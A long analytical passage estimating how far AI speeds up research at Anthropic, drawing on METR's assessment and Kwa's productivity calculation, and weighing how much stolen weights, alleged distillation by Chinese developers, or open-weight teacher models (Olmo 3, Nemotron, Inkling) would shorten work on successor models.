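Anthropic reports how much AI speeds up overall progress in its system cards, which describe the capabilities and risks of new models. In the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, it said that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress and lay mostly in engineering, not research judgement. In its August risk report, the company said research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, it again found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors).

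Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he looked for acceleration in the laboratories' charts and judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. If AI were already making research much faster, one might expect scores on such tasks to climb.

The best evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). Anthropic gave outside researchers access to training data, computing figures, scores for unreleased models and about 15 members of staff for the assessment. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled compared with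 March 2024 to October 2025, though an increase of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, though this too is very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times. This is less than a doubling, so METR's central figures are compatible with the Opus 5.5 card, although a doubling due to AI is well within the range of uncertainty.

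METR's findings weaken Naam's case but don't settle it. Thezvi notes that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Mythos. The data on unreleased models make that harder to believe. They also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5, a small model.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the results already cross the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR also reviewed public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

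The doubling warrants caution for several reasons. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on everything else. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from the rest.

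### From eight times the code to less than twice the pace

Claude can write nearly all of a company's code without making the company much faster. In the earlier example of a ten-week project, if Claude wrote all the code instantly, the seven weeks of training runs and analysis would remain, so the team would finish projects only 1.4 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, works backwards from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code to the change in what one researcher achieves. The simplest version of the calculation is:

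$$U=M^{\beta}$$

Here M is how many times as much code a researcher produces, β is the share of working time that coding took before AI, and U is how many times as much research they get done. Kwa assumes that coding took half the time and that AI helps with nothing else. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

This is more than the ten-week example would allow. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their code output, however fast Claude wrote it. An eightfold rise therefore means they have moved towards work that uses more code, perhaps by running more experiments instead of thinking for longer. Kwa also tried a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code substitutes for other work, and the estimate stayed within about 3% of 2.8 over much of that range,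 provided that all code is equally valuable.

In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same extent, the real increase is about 4.4 times. AI also probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and the two effects together would leave researchers about twice as productive. People also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. After weighing these problems, Kwa gives a central estimate of around 2.5 times, which excludes any help with reading, planning or analysis.

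If a company's researchers become 2.8 times as productive, its models improve less than 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need chips. Using a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives computing power nearly as much weight as labour, Kwa estimates that they would improve 1.77 times as fast. On this formula, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of improvement.

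Anthropic reports bottlenecks of this kind. Its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its staff have more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue.

### What a thief gets with the weights

Someone who stole the weights would get the model but not the other things Anthropic's speed-up depends on: the agent software around the model, the internal code and data it works on, the staff who check its output, and the chips that run the experiments.

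METR's figure compares Anthropic's recent pace with its pace up to October 2025, when staff already had the coding models of that time. Because this baseline already includes AI, the figure is unusually relevant to the value of a stolen model. A pace 1.7 times as fast is a rough estimate of what a developer gains by replacing 2024 and 2025 models with the best internal models of late 2026, if it has everything else that Anthropic has. A thief that already uses Kimi K3, or a good model of its own, would start from a higher baseline and gain less.

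The thief would also have to steal the right model. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's acceleration comes from unreleased models that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. A thief who copied Model 2 in July would have been two models behind by the end of October. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and 12 is surely too high, but the polls suggest that staff find each new model considerably more useful than the last.

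The agent software can make a large difference, as MiniMax's 30% gain and Rank and colleagues' tests show. Anthropic's most-used internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at once. A thief could start with public software and have the stolen model improve it, as MiniMax did with M2.7. This work would probably delay the benefits of the theft by weeks or months without removing them.

A thief could also partly replace the developer's internal code, because a capable model can work on a codebase it has never seen. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. A stolen model could presumably diagnose similar failures on the thief's cluster.

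Anthropic's records of what it has tried and learned are harder to replace. The company told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up risked giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also has a commercial reason for secrecy. But if McCandlish is right, rivals lack methods that would speed them up, and a thief who takes only the weights would lack them too.

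A thief would not need many people to stop agents from doing damage. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and only about 50 reach a person. Judging whether the research is any good takes far more skilled attention, and Anthropic and OpenAI both still rely on people for it. A thief's researchers may know less about frontier training than Anthropic's do. They might gain more from the model's advice, since Claude did best where the researcher had gone wrong. But they would also be worse at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones, and Claude's suggestions were usually the worse choice when the researcher was already on the right track.

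The stolen model might make a shortage of chips a bigger problem. A group of agents can propose and set up far more experiments than a human team, but each experiment still takes as much computing power, and the agents need chips too. METR saw no sign that a lack of computing power would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. But a thief with a tenth of Anthropic's chips would have to choose between running more agents and running the experiments they propose.

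## Companies accused of training on rivals' models

Anthropic's figures come from a developer that has staff, code and chips as well as its model. The Chinese companies that American developers accuse of copying their models had much less to work with. They allegedly collected answers from models they could use only as customers, and nobody claims they had the weights. But they were building commercial models in a hurry, often with fewer chips than their rivals, so a thief might well look more like them than like Anthropic.

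### What the companies allegedly used the models for

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in total, divided very unevenly among the three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
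| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading by rubric, answers that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning in long tasks, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by giving it grading tasks. It also showed Claude finished answers and asked it to write out step-by-step reasoning that might have led to them. Someone who had the weights could read the model's real reasoning instead of a reconstruction. Anthropic adds that campaigns like these aim either to collect good answers for training or to generate the tens of thousands of practice tasks that reinforcement learning needs. In the second case, the rival's model supplies only the problems, and the student model makes its own attempts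 at solving them.

The same month, OpenAI sent Congress its own complaint about attempts to extract its models' reasoning. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), both American companies blamed firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI widened the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the American models that each company allegedly used. For example, by the middle of 2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning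 capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

The agencies also allege that MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine code for its internal software. Anthropic's disclosure leaves out this kind of engineering help but covers the other main uses of a stolen model: worked answers, practice tasks and grades. The companies could do all four without the weights, though they could not see the output probabilities that the most efficient training methods need.

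The agencies don't say how much of MiniMax's engineering Claude Code did, or whether any project finished sooner because of it. They date MiniMax's activity to late 2025. By March 2026, MiniMax was saying its own M2.7 could do much of its researchers' routine work. If both accounts are right, MiniMax may have needed a rival's model as an assistant only briefly, until its own was good enough.

Many of the models on the agencies' lists are small or old. Moonshot's list includes GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3, and StepFun's includes GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A company looking for the best worked answers would be unlikely to choose these models. They are better suited to bulk work such as cleaning and labelling data, where a stolen frontier model would add very little. Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

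### Shorter timelines, by an unknown amount

The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that companies that distil American models on this scale see "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training. This is the official statement that bears most directly on how much a stolen model would speed up work on its successor. However, the agencies don't say how many months distillation saves, or whether they are comparing it with training without a teacher model or with using a good open-weight model as the teacher.

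The agencies' other claims about savings are equally general. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports the agencies' claim that distillation can reduce the need for computing power, electricity and foundational research. The agencies also say DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from others. They may be right about the omission, but they do not estimate that cost. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out earlier experiments, so adding the cost of the data would still not show how much money or time distillation saved on the whole project.

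The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The scale is evidence that the companies thought the answers were worth having. But answers are cheap compared with the rest of model development, so a company might collect millions of them for a fairly small improvement.

A crude comparison gives weak evidence that Claude's answers were not the main source of these companies' progress. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, so if Claude's answers mattered most, MiniMax should have been well ahead. Yet TechInformed reported that when Anthropic made its accusation, all three companies had models in the top 15 of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. The evidence is weak because the companies differ in staff and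 chips, Anthropic could count only the traffic that it detected on its own models, and DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models.

### Do the dates fit DeepSeek's models?

The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the 12 existed. But both names also cover later updates, and the table shows the first update that followed each of the newer American models.

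| Alleged teacher | Released | Next update of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

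The updates therefore explain most of the list. Some of the gaps are very short: Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before R1-0528, so it is more likely to have contributed to V3.1. (DeepSeek also released an experimental version of V3.2 on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too soon to have used it.)

Updates can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 is on the list, though. Even if "mid-2025" extends to the end of August, that model came out a month later. Either the period or at least one model on the list is wrong. The error may just be careless drafting, and the agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish. But outsiders can't rely on the advisory to date DeepSeek's use of each teacher model.

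The dates matter most for the original R1, whose release convinced many people that China was catching up. Of the models the agencies list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller version were available in time, and none was a reasoning model. The researcher Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects that, around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model then was o1, which the agencies do not list. DeepSeek's experiments also give another explanation for R1's ability, since R1-Zero did nearly as well on AIME after training without any worked answers.

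R1 might still have benefited from American models in other ways, such as better fine-tuning data or model-written text on the web. But the advisory is much better evidence that DeepSeek used American models to improve its later versions than that it needed them for its breakthrough.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The accusation against Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more specific. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Claude Fable 5 data, but they gave no amount or date.

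Moonshot released a preview of K3 on 16 July. The Japanese news report *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (ASCII.jp, 2026) dates Fable's release to 1 July and mentions doubts about whether 15 days was long enough for large-scale distillation. Moonshot may have had somewhat longer. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, 37 days before the preview, so some customers may have had the model before 1 July. Moonshot also planned to publish K3's full weights only on 27 July, which would have given it another 11 days if it was still training K3 after the preview.

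Fifteen days would have been tight but possible. DeepSeek made about 805,000 worked answers for R1. Collecting that many in ten days would have taken Moonshot around 80,000 a day, which seems possible for a company that had already had millions of exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's final training of R1 took about 80 hours, or a little over three days. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1, so Moonshot would have needed more chips or more time. It would also have had almost no time left to test the result.

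The interval was too short for Fable to have played a larger role. Pretraining a model of K3's size takes weeks or months, so Moonshot must have had a nearly finished model when Fable came out. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but they can't have shaped the base model or replaced the many experiments that led to it.

So Fable could hardly have brought K3's launch forward by more than a few days. It could still have produced a successor speed-up. If Fable's answers raised K3 to a level that Moonshot would otherwise have reached only with its next model, they might have saved Moonshot several months. Finding out would require comparing K3 with a version trained without those answers, which only Moonshot could make.

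K3's behaviour also provides some evidence. The Insider, a Russian outlet, reports in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed the model's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3's training text included a good deal of Claude's writing. It doesn't show which Claude model wrote it, and Anthropic had already reported 3.4 million exchanges between Moonshot and older versions five months earlier. Some of the text might also have come from conversations that other people had posted online.

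*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers disputed the White House's account, citing a lack of evidence for distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Kratsios's own statement also contains a competing explanation. He said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export rules restrict, and had used such chips in Thailand. If he is right, some of K3's progress came from better hardware, and it is hard to say how much, if any, came from Fable.

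### How much the answers were worth

In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He had worked on Olmo 3, an openly documented American model whose supervised fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. By this estimate, the two companies collected enough text to make a real difference to their post-training.

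The total scales with the number of tokens per exchange, which is a guess. If the exchanges averaged 5,355 tokens, as the examples that DeepSeek made for R1 did, the total would be about 88 billion tokens. A developer would also discard many of the answers after checking them. Lambert himself calls quantity a crude measure of impact.

He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, V4, and suspected they came from a small team unknown to much of the company. R1's fine-tuning set had more than five times as many examples.

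Lambert thought the larger collections could meaningfully improve a model, but he would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in the Chinese companies' post-training abilities. The successor still needs a great deal of reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and the companies' published research convinced him that they do this very well. Adding a teacher's answers to an existing training pipeline is also difficult. Researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, so a company has to test which answers help.

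Lambert does think a company can benefit a lot in areas where it has no training pipeline of its own. Training on a quick batch of answers from the leading model can help it catch up much sooner than it would have alone. His example in February was Claude Opus 4.6's skill at long, multi-step tasks, which no other model quite matched. He expected this advantage to fade within months, as the advantage in mathematics already had, because other models would become good enough to provide the same kind of training data.

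This is the judgement of one researcher, who has used the same technique in his own work. But it fits the experiments better than the agencies' description of distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, because a stronger teacher model in those experiments also helped a lot with some kinds of data and hardly at all with others.

Lambert also describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. A company that pays to use another's model gets its answers from chips that someone else bought and runs. For a Chinese developer that can't get enough chips, this may be a large part of the attraction. A thief would lose that advantage because it would have to run the stolen model on its own hardware. At RAND's rate of half a cent per thousand tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost about $2 million, which most serious developers could easily afford. At a hundred times that rate,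 the cost would be $200 million, more than MiniMax's R&D computing bill for a year. A thief short of chips would then have to choose its questions carefully or use a cheaper model for most of them.

### Denials and an admission

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had publicly responded when TechInformed covered the accusations. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Outsiders therefore lack the companies' own account of how they used American models, though the companies' silence is not an admission.

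China's government has answered more forcefully. When the White House made a general accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Ministry of Commerce replied to the September advisory within a day, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called the accusation baseless. It also argued, more in defense of distillation than in denial, that the method is neutral and used by companies everywhere, and that American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance.

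Anthropic supports export controls on chips, which gives it a reason to emphasise how much distillation helps. In its disclosure, it argues that the accused companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models, and so should not count as evidence that the controls have failed. China's government has a reason to play down the benefit of distillation.

At least one American developer has admitted to training on a rival's technology. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked him in court whether his company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models, according to TechRound, which cites The New York Times. He later told the court that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice.

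"Partly" is vague, and Musk didn't estimate how much time xAI saved. But xAI has some of the largest computing clusters in the world, so a shortage of chips can't be the only reason to train on a rival's answers. If the practice is as common as Musk says, stealing a model would also help a company less, because the company would probably already be training on rivals' answers.

### Could anyone measure the benefit in months?

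Anthropic says that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in "a fraction of the time" that independent development would take. The agencies also make a claim about timelines, but neither they nor Anthropic give a figure. Lambert doubts that the effect will be easy to measure as a difference in time. Estimating the months saved would require knowing when the same company would have reached the same level without the rival model's answers.

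An effective block on copying would nearly provide that comparison. The Chinese companies should fall further behind once they lose access if they owe most of their progress to American models, but little should change if they owe it mainly to their own work. Kratsios seems to expect them to fall behind. Axios reports that he argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, as American companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation.

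Nobody has been able to run this test yet. Anthropic said in February that it was strengthening its defences, and K3 came close to the best American models in July. But the agencies say Moonshot was using Fable by then, so K3's performance may not show that it no longer needed Claude. The agencies also advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

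Companies that use accounts can also switch to new models as they come out. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows that a developer with a working pipeline can change teachers almost at once, and that MiniMax thought a newer teacher was worth the effort, though not how much the new answers improved MiniMax's model. A thief with a single stolen copy couldn't switch, so competitors who pay for access might soon have the stronger teacher.

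## Developers who build with other developers' open weights

Some developers lawfully hold another company's weights because the company has published them. They can run and retrain the model as freely as a thief could, and like a thief who took only the weights, they usually lack the model's training data and parts of its training recipe. Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model and sell the result, but a thief's position is closer to that of developers who train a new model from scratch and use downloaded ones as teachers and graders.

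### Where the parallel fails

The biggest difference is model quality. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so a thief would have a stronger teacher model than these developers had.

Developers who publish a model also help others run it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), for example, lists the chips the model needs and five software packages that can run it. Inkling represents word order in an unusual way, and Thinking Machines worked with outside engineers to make public software support it. Someone who stole such a model without its code would have to write that software themselves, which would probably take good engineers days or weeks.

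A developer who builds with open weights may finish sooner without gaining an advantage over competitors, because they can all download the same model. A thief could gain an advantage because its rivals would not have the stolen model.

Lawful builders also face limits that a thief would ignore. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, found that a public collection of mathematics text improved its models. But Meta's Llama models had generated the text, and the licence carried restrictions, so Ai2 made its own version with a different model.

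### Where Olmo 3 used other models

Ai2's Olmo 3 is the best-documented case, because Ai2 published the training data and code as well as the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes which models helped at each stage. The table covers the 32-billion-weight reasoning version. Midtraining is a short stage of training on carefully chosen text, between pretraining and fine-tuning.

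| Stage | Main outside models | What they supplied | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None | Nothing (the text is natural) | 0 of 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Qwen3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o-mini and others | Rewritten pages, questions, reasoning | About 57 of 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 | Worked answers | 2.25 million examples |
| Preference training | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | A better and a worse answer to each prompt | 200,000 pairs |
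| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3 32B | Grades for open-ended chat | About a fifth of 105,000 prompts |

Midtraining raised the base model's average score in mathematics from 48.4 to 69.7, and in programming from 29.8 to 39.7. These gains can't all be attributed to the teacher models, because more than 40% of the tokens were ordinary code, scientific papers and web pages.

Ai2 also tested many of the datasets separately, usually by training briefly on five billion tokens from each and five billion of web text. Mathematics pages rewritten by Qwen3 raised the score on a set of competition problems by 18.5 points. The Llama-written collection with the restrictive licence had raised it by 16.0 points with fewer tokens. For a second collection, the gains were 8.0 points with Qwen3's text and 7.0 with Llama's. The choice of teacher made little difference, as in the earlier experiments on rewriting.

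Almost four-fifths of the worked answers came from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model the same size as the student. Generating the 20 billion tokens that Lambert counted in the fine-tuning set would have cost about $100,000 at RAND's rate. Ai2 probably spent less, since it took many of the answers from collections that others had already published. By comparison, Ai2 puts the cost of chip time for training the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model at $2.75 million.

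Ai2 also filtered the answers, removing unfinished reasoning, answers that mentioned other AI developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. A thief would need to do similar filtering if it didn't want its new model to identify itself as the victim's model.

None of these uses requires output probabilities, so a paying customer of a closed model could have done the same. Ai2 did use closed models from OpenAI for some of the work. It used GPT-4o-mini to turn online discussions into 21.6 billion tokens of quiz questions, and GPT-4.1 to write tests for programming problems. Olmo 3 is therefore good evidence about the value of teachers and graders, but it provides little evidence about what having the weights adds.

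### When imitation stopped helping

After the first round of fine-tuning, Ai2 trained the model on more reasoning, this time from Qwen3 32B, and it got worse. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation.

Ai2 then used the same kind of answers in another way. It paired each answer from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, and trained Olmo to prefer the larger model's answer. A developer doesn't need a frontier model to write the bad answers. Olmo learned from the difference between good and bad reasoning, and its scores rose on most tests.

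The next table shows scores after each stage. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Test | Worked answers | Preference pairs | First reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
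| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |

The finished model, Olmo 3.1, beat Qwen3 32B on 7 of the 16 tests in Ai2's main comparison, in some cases very narrowly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* came out in May 2025 and Ai2's report in December, so Ai2 took about seven months to roughly match Qwen3 32B.

Olmo passed its teacher on AIME only during reinforcement learning. The longer run took another 21 days on 224 chips, and scores were still rising when Ai2 ran out of computing power. The large gain on IFBench is less impressive than it looks, because Ai2 trained the model on very similar instructions.

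Olmo remained about ten points behind on GPQA's science questions. Ai2 thinks the smaller version of Olmo 3 trails Qwen3 on knowledge mainly because Alibaba distilled its small models from its largest one. If so, a large stolen teacher might help with knowledge where a 32-billion-weight teacher did not, at least for students the size of the smaller Olmo 3.

Ai2's schedule also limits how much time a better teacher could have saved. The first 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days. Ai2 spent 47 of those days training the base model, almost all of them on text that no teacher had written. Even a teacher that eliminated the other nine days would have shortened the schedule by only 16%.

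Those 56 days do not include the search for a recipe, which a better teacher might have shortened. For mathematics alone, Ai2 compared 25 sources of data in 80 short training runs and kept five. It also tried five kinds of model-written web text from the chip company NVIDIA and found only the questions and answers worth using. A thief would have to test its teacher's data in the same way.

### More chips, and better teachers

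NVIDIA trains its own Nemotron models, has no trouble getting chips, and publishes much of its training data. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding model-written legal text to the pretraining of a smaller Nemotron model raised its average score on a test of legal reasoning from 64.6 to 74.7.

Ten points is a large gain from one collection. But the comparison is with a model trained without the legal text, so it can't show whether a stronger teacher would have written better text. NVIDIA has also published the model that graded answers during Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, which gives a thief one more free alternative to a stolen grader.

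NVIDIA is not ahead of other open-weight developers, despite having free teacher models and plenty of chips. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3.5 Super solved 71.1% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 77.8% and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash solved 79.1%. On a version of the test with more programming languages, Nemotron scored 67.7% and the best competitor scored 79.0%. These competitors aren't necessarily the models that NVIDIA learned from, and NVIDIA works hard to make its models cheap to run. Still, if good teachers were most of what a developer needed, NVIDIA should be doing better.

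Thinking Machines used other developers' open-weight models to help train a new model, which is closer to what a thief would want to do. The company, led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released the model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. It trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then began post-training by fine-tuning it on data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

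Thinking Machines says this stage used a small fraction of the computing power. Most went on reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks and its reasoning scores rose throughout. The company doesn't say how much data the teachers generated, what that data cost, or how Inkling would have done without it. The worked answers probably got Inkling past the early period when a base model fails most tasks and learns little from its attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows that a large model can get through that period without such help, so the teachers may have saved time without being essential.

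Inkling overtook Kimi K2.5, the one teacher that the company names. It scored higher on 16 of the 19 capability tests that its model card reports for both models. Its lead was widest in work with software tools. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and Kimi K2.5 scored 51.3%. Inkling was slightly behind on GPQA, with 87.2% to Kimi K2.5's 87.9%. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), came out in February, and Inkling overtook the model about five months later.

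By then Moonshot had a newer model, Kimi K2.6, which beat Inkling on 12 of the same 19 tests. Moonshot also released the preview of K3 the day after Inkling came out. Similarly, by the time a thief with a single stolen copy surpassed that model, the victim could easily have built a better one.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Thinking Machines developed Inkling in less than nine months, and contrasts this with years of development at OpenAI and Anthropic. The teacher models can explain only part of this speed. If the work took close to nine months, K2.5 did not exist for roughly the first three months. Thinking Machines also had NVIDIA's GB300 systems, experienced staff and other developers' published methods. For instance, part of Inkling's architecture largely follows DeepSeek-V3.

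Thinking Machines' smaller model, Inkling-Small, matches or beats Inkling on many tests, even though it has 276 billion weights to Inkling's 975 billion. The company attributes this to improvements in the pretraining data and recipe, which someone who stole Inkling's weights would not have obtained.

### How far open models trail

The value of a stolen teacher model depends on how soon an equally good open-weight model is released. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

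How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a furniture-assembly test of visual and spatial reasoning.

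The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and concluded that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag would then be nearly eight months. However, the post notes that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the lag look longer than it is.

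Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general tests, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity. (CAISI is the American government's counterpart to UK AISI.) Neither the general tests nor the cybersecurity assessment measures research ability, which matters more to someone building a successor.

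Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are based on past releases. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) finds the earliest closed model that had reached a given open model's score. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. A thief who had taken Fable 5 would want to know how long open models would need to get from 51 to 60, and the 3.4-month lag can be used to estimate that only if it stays the same.

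### Released and unreleased models

If open models stay four months behind closed ones, a free model of about the same quality should appear four months after a closed model's release. A closed model stolen on its release day would therefore be the better teacher for about four months, and one stolen two months later for only about two. After that, the stolen model has little to add. The length of this advantage isn't the same as the time saved on the successor.

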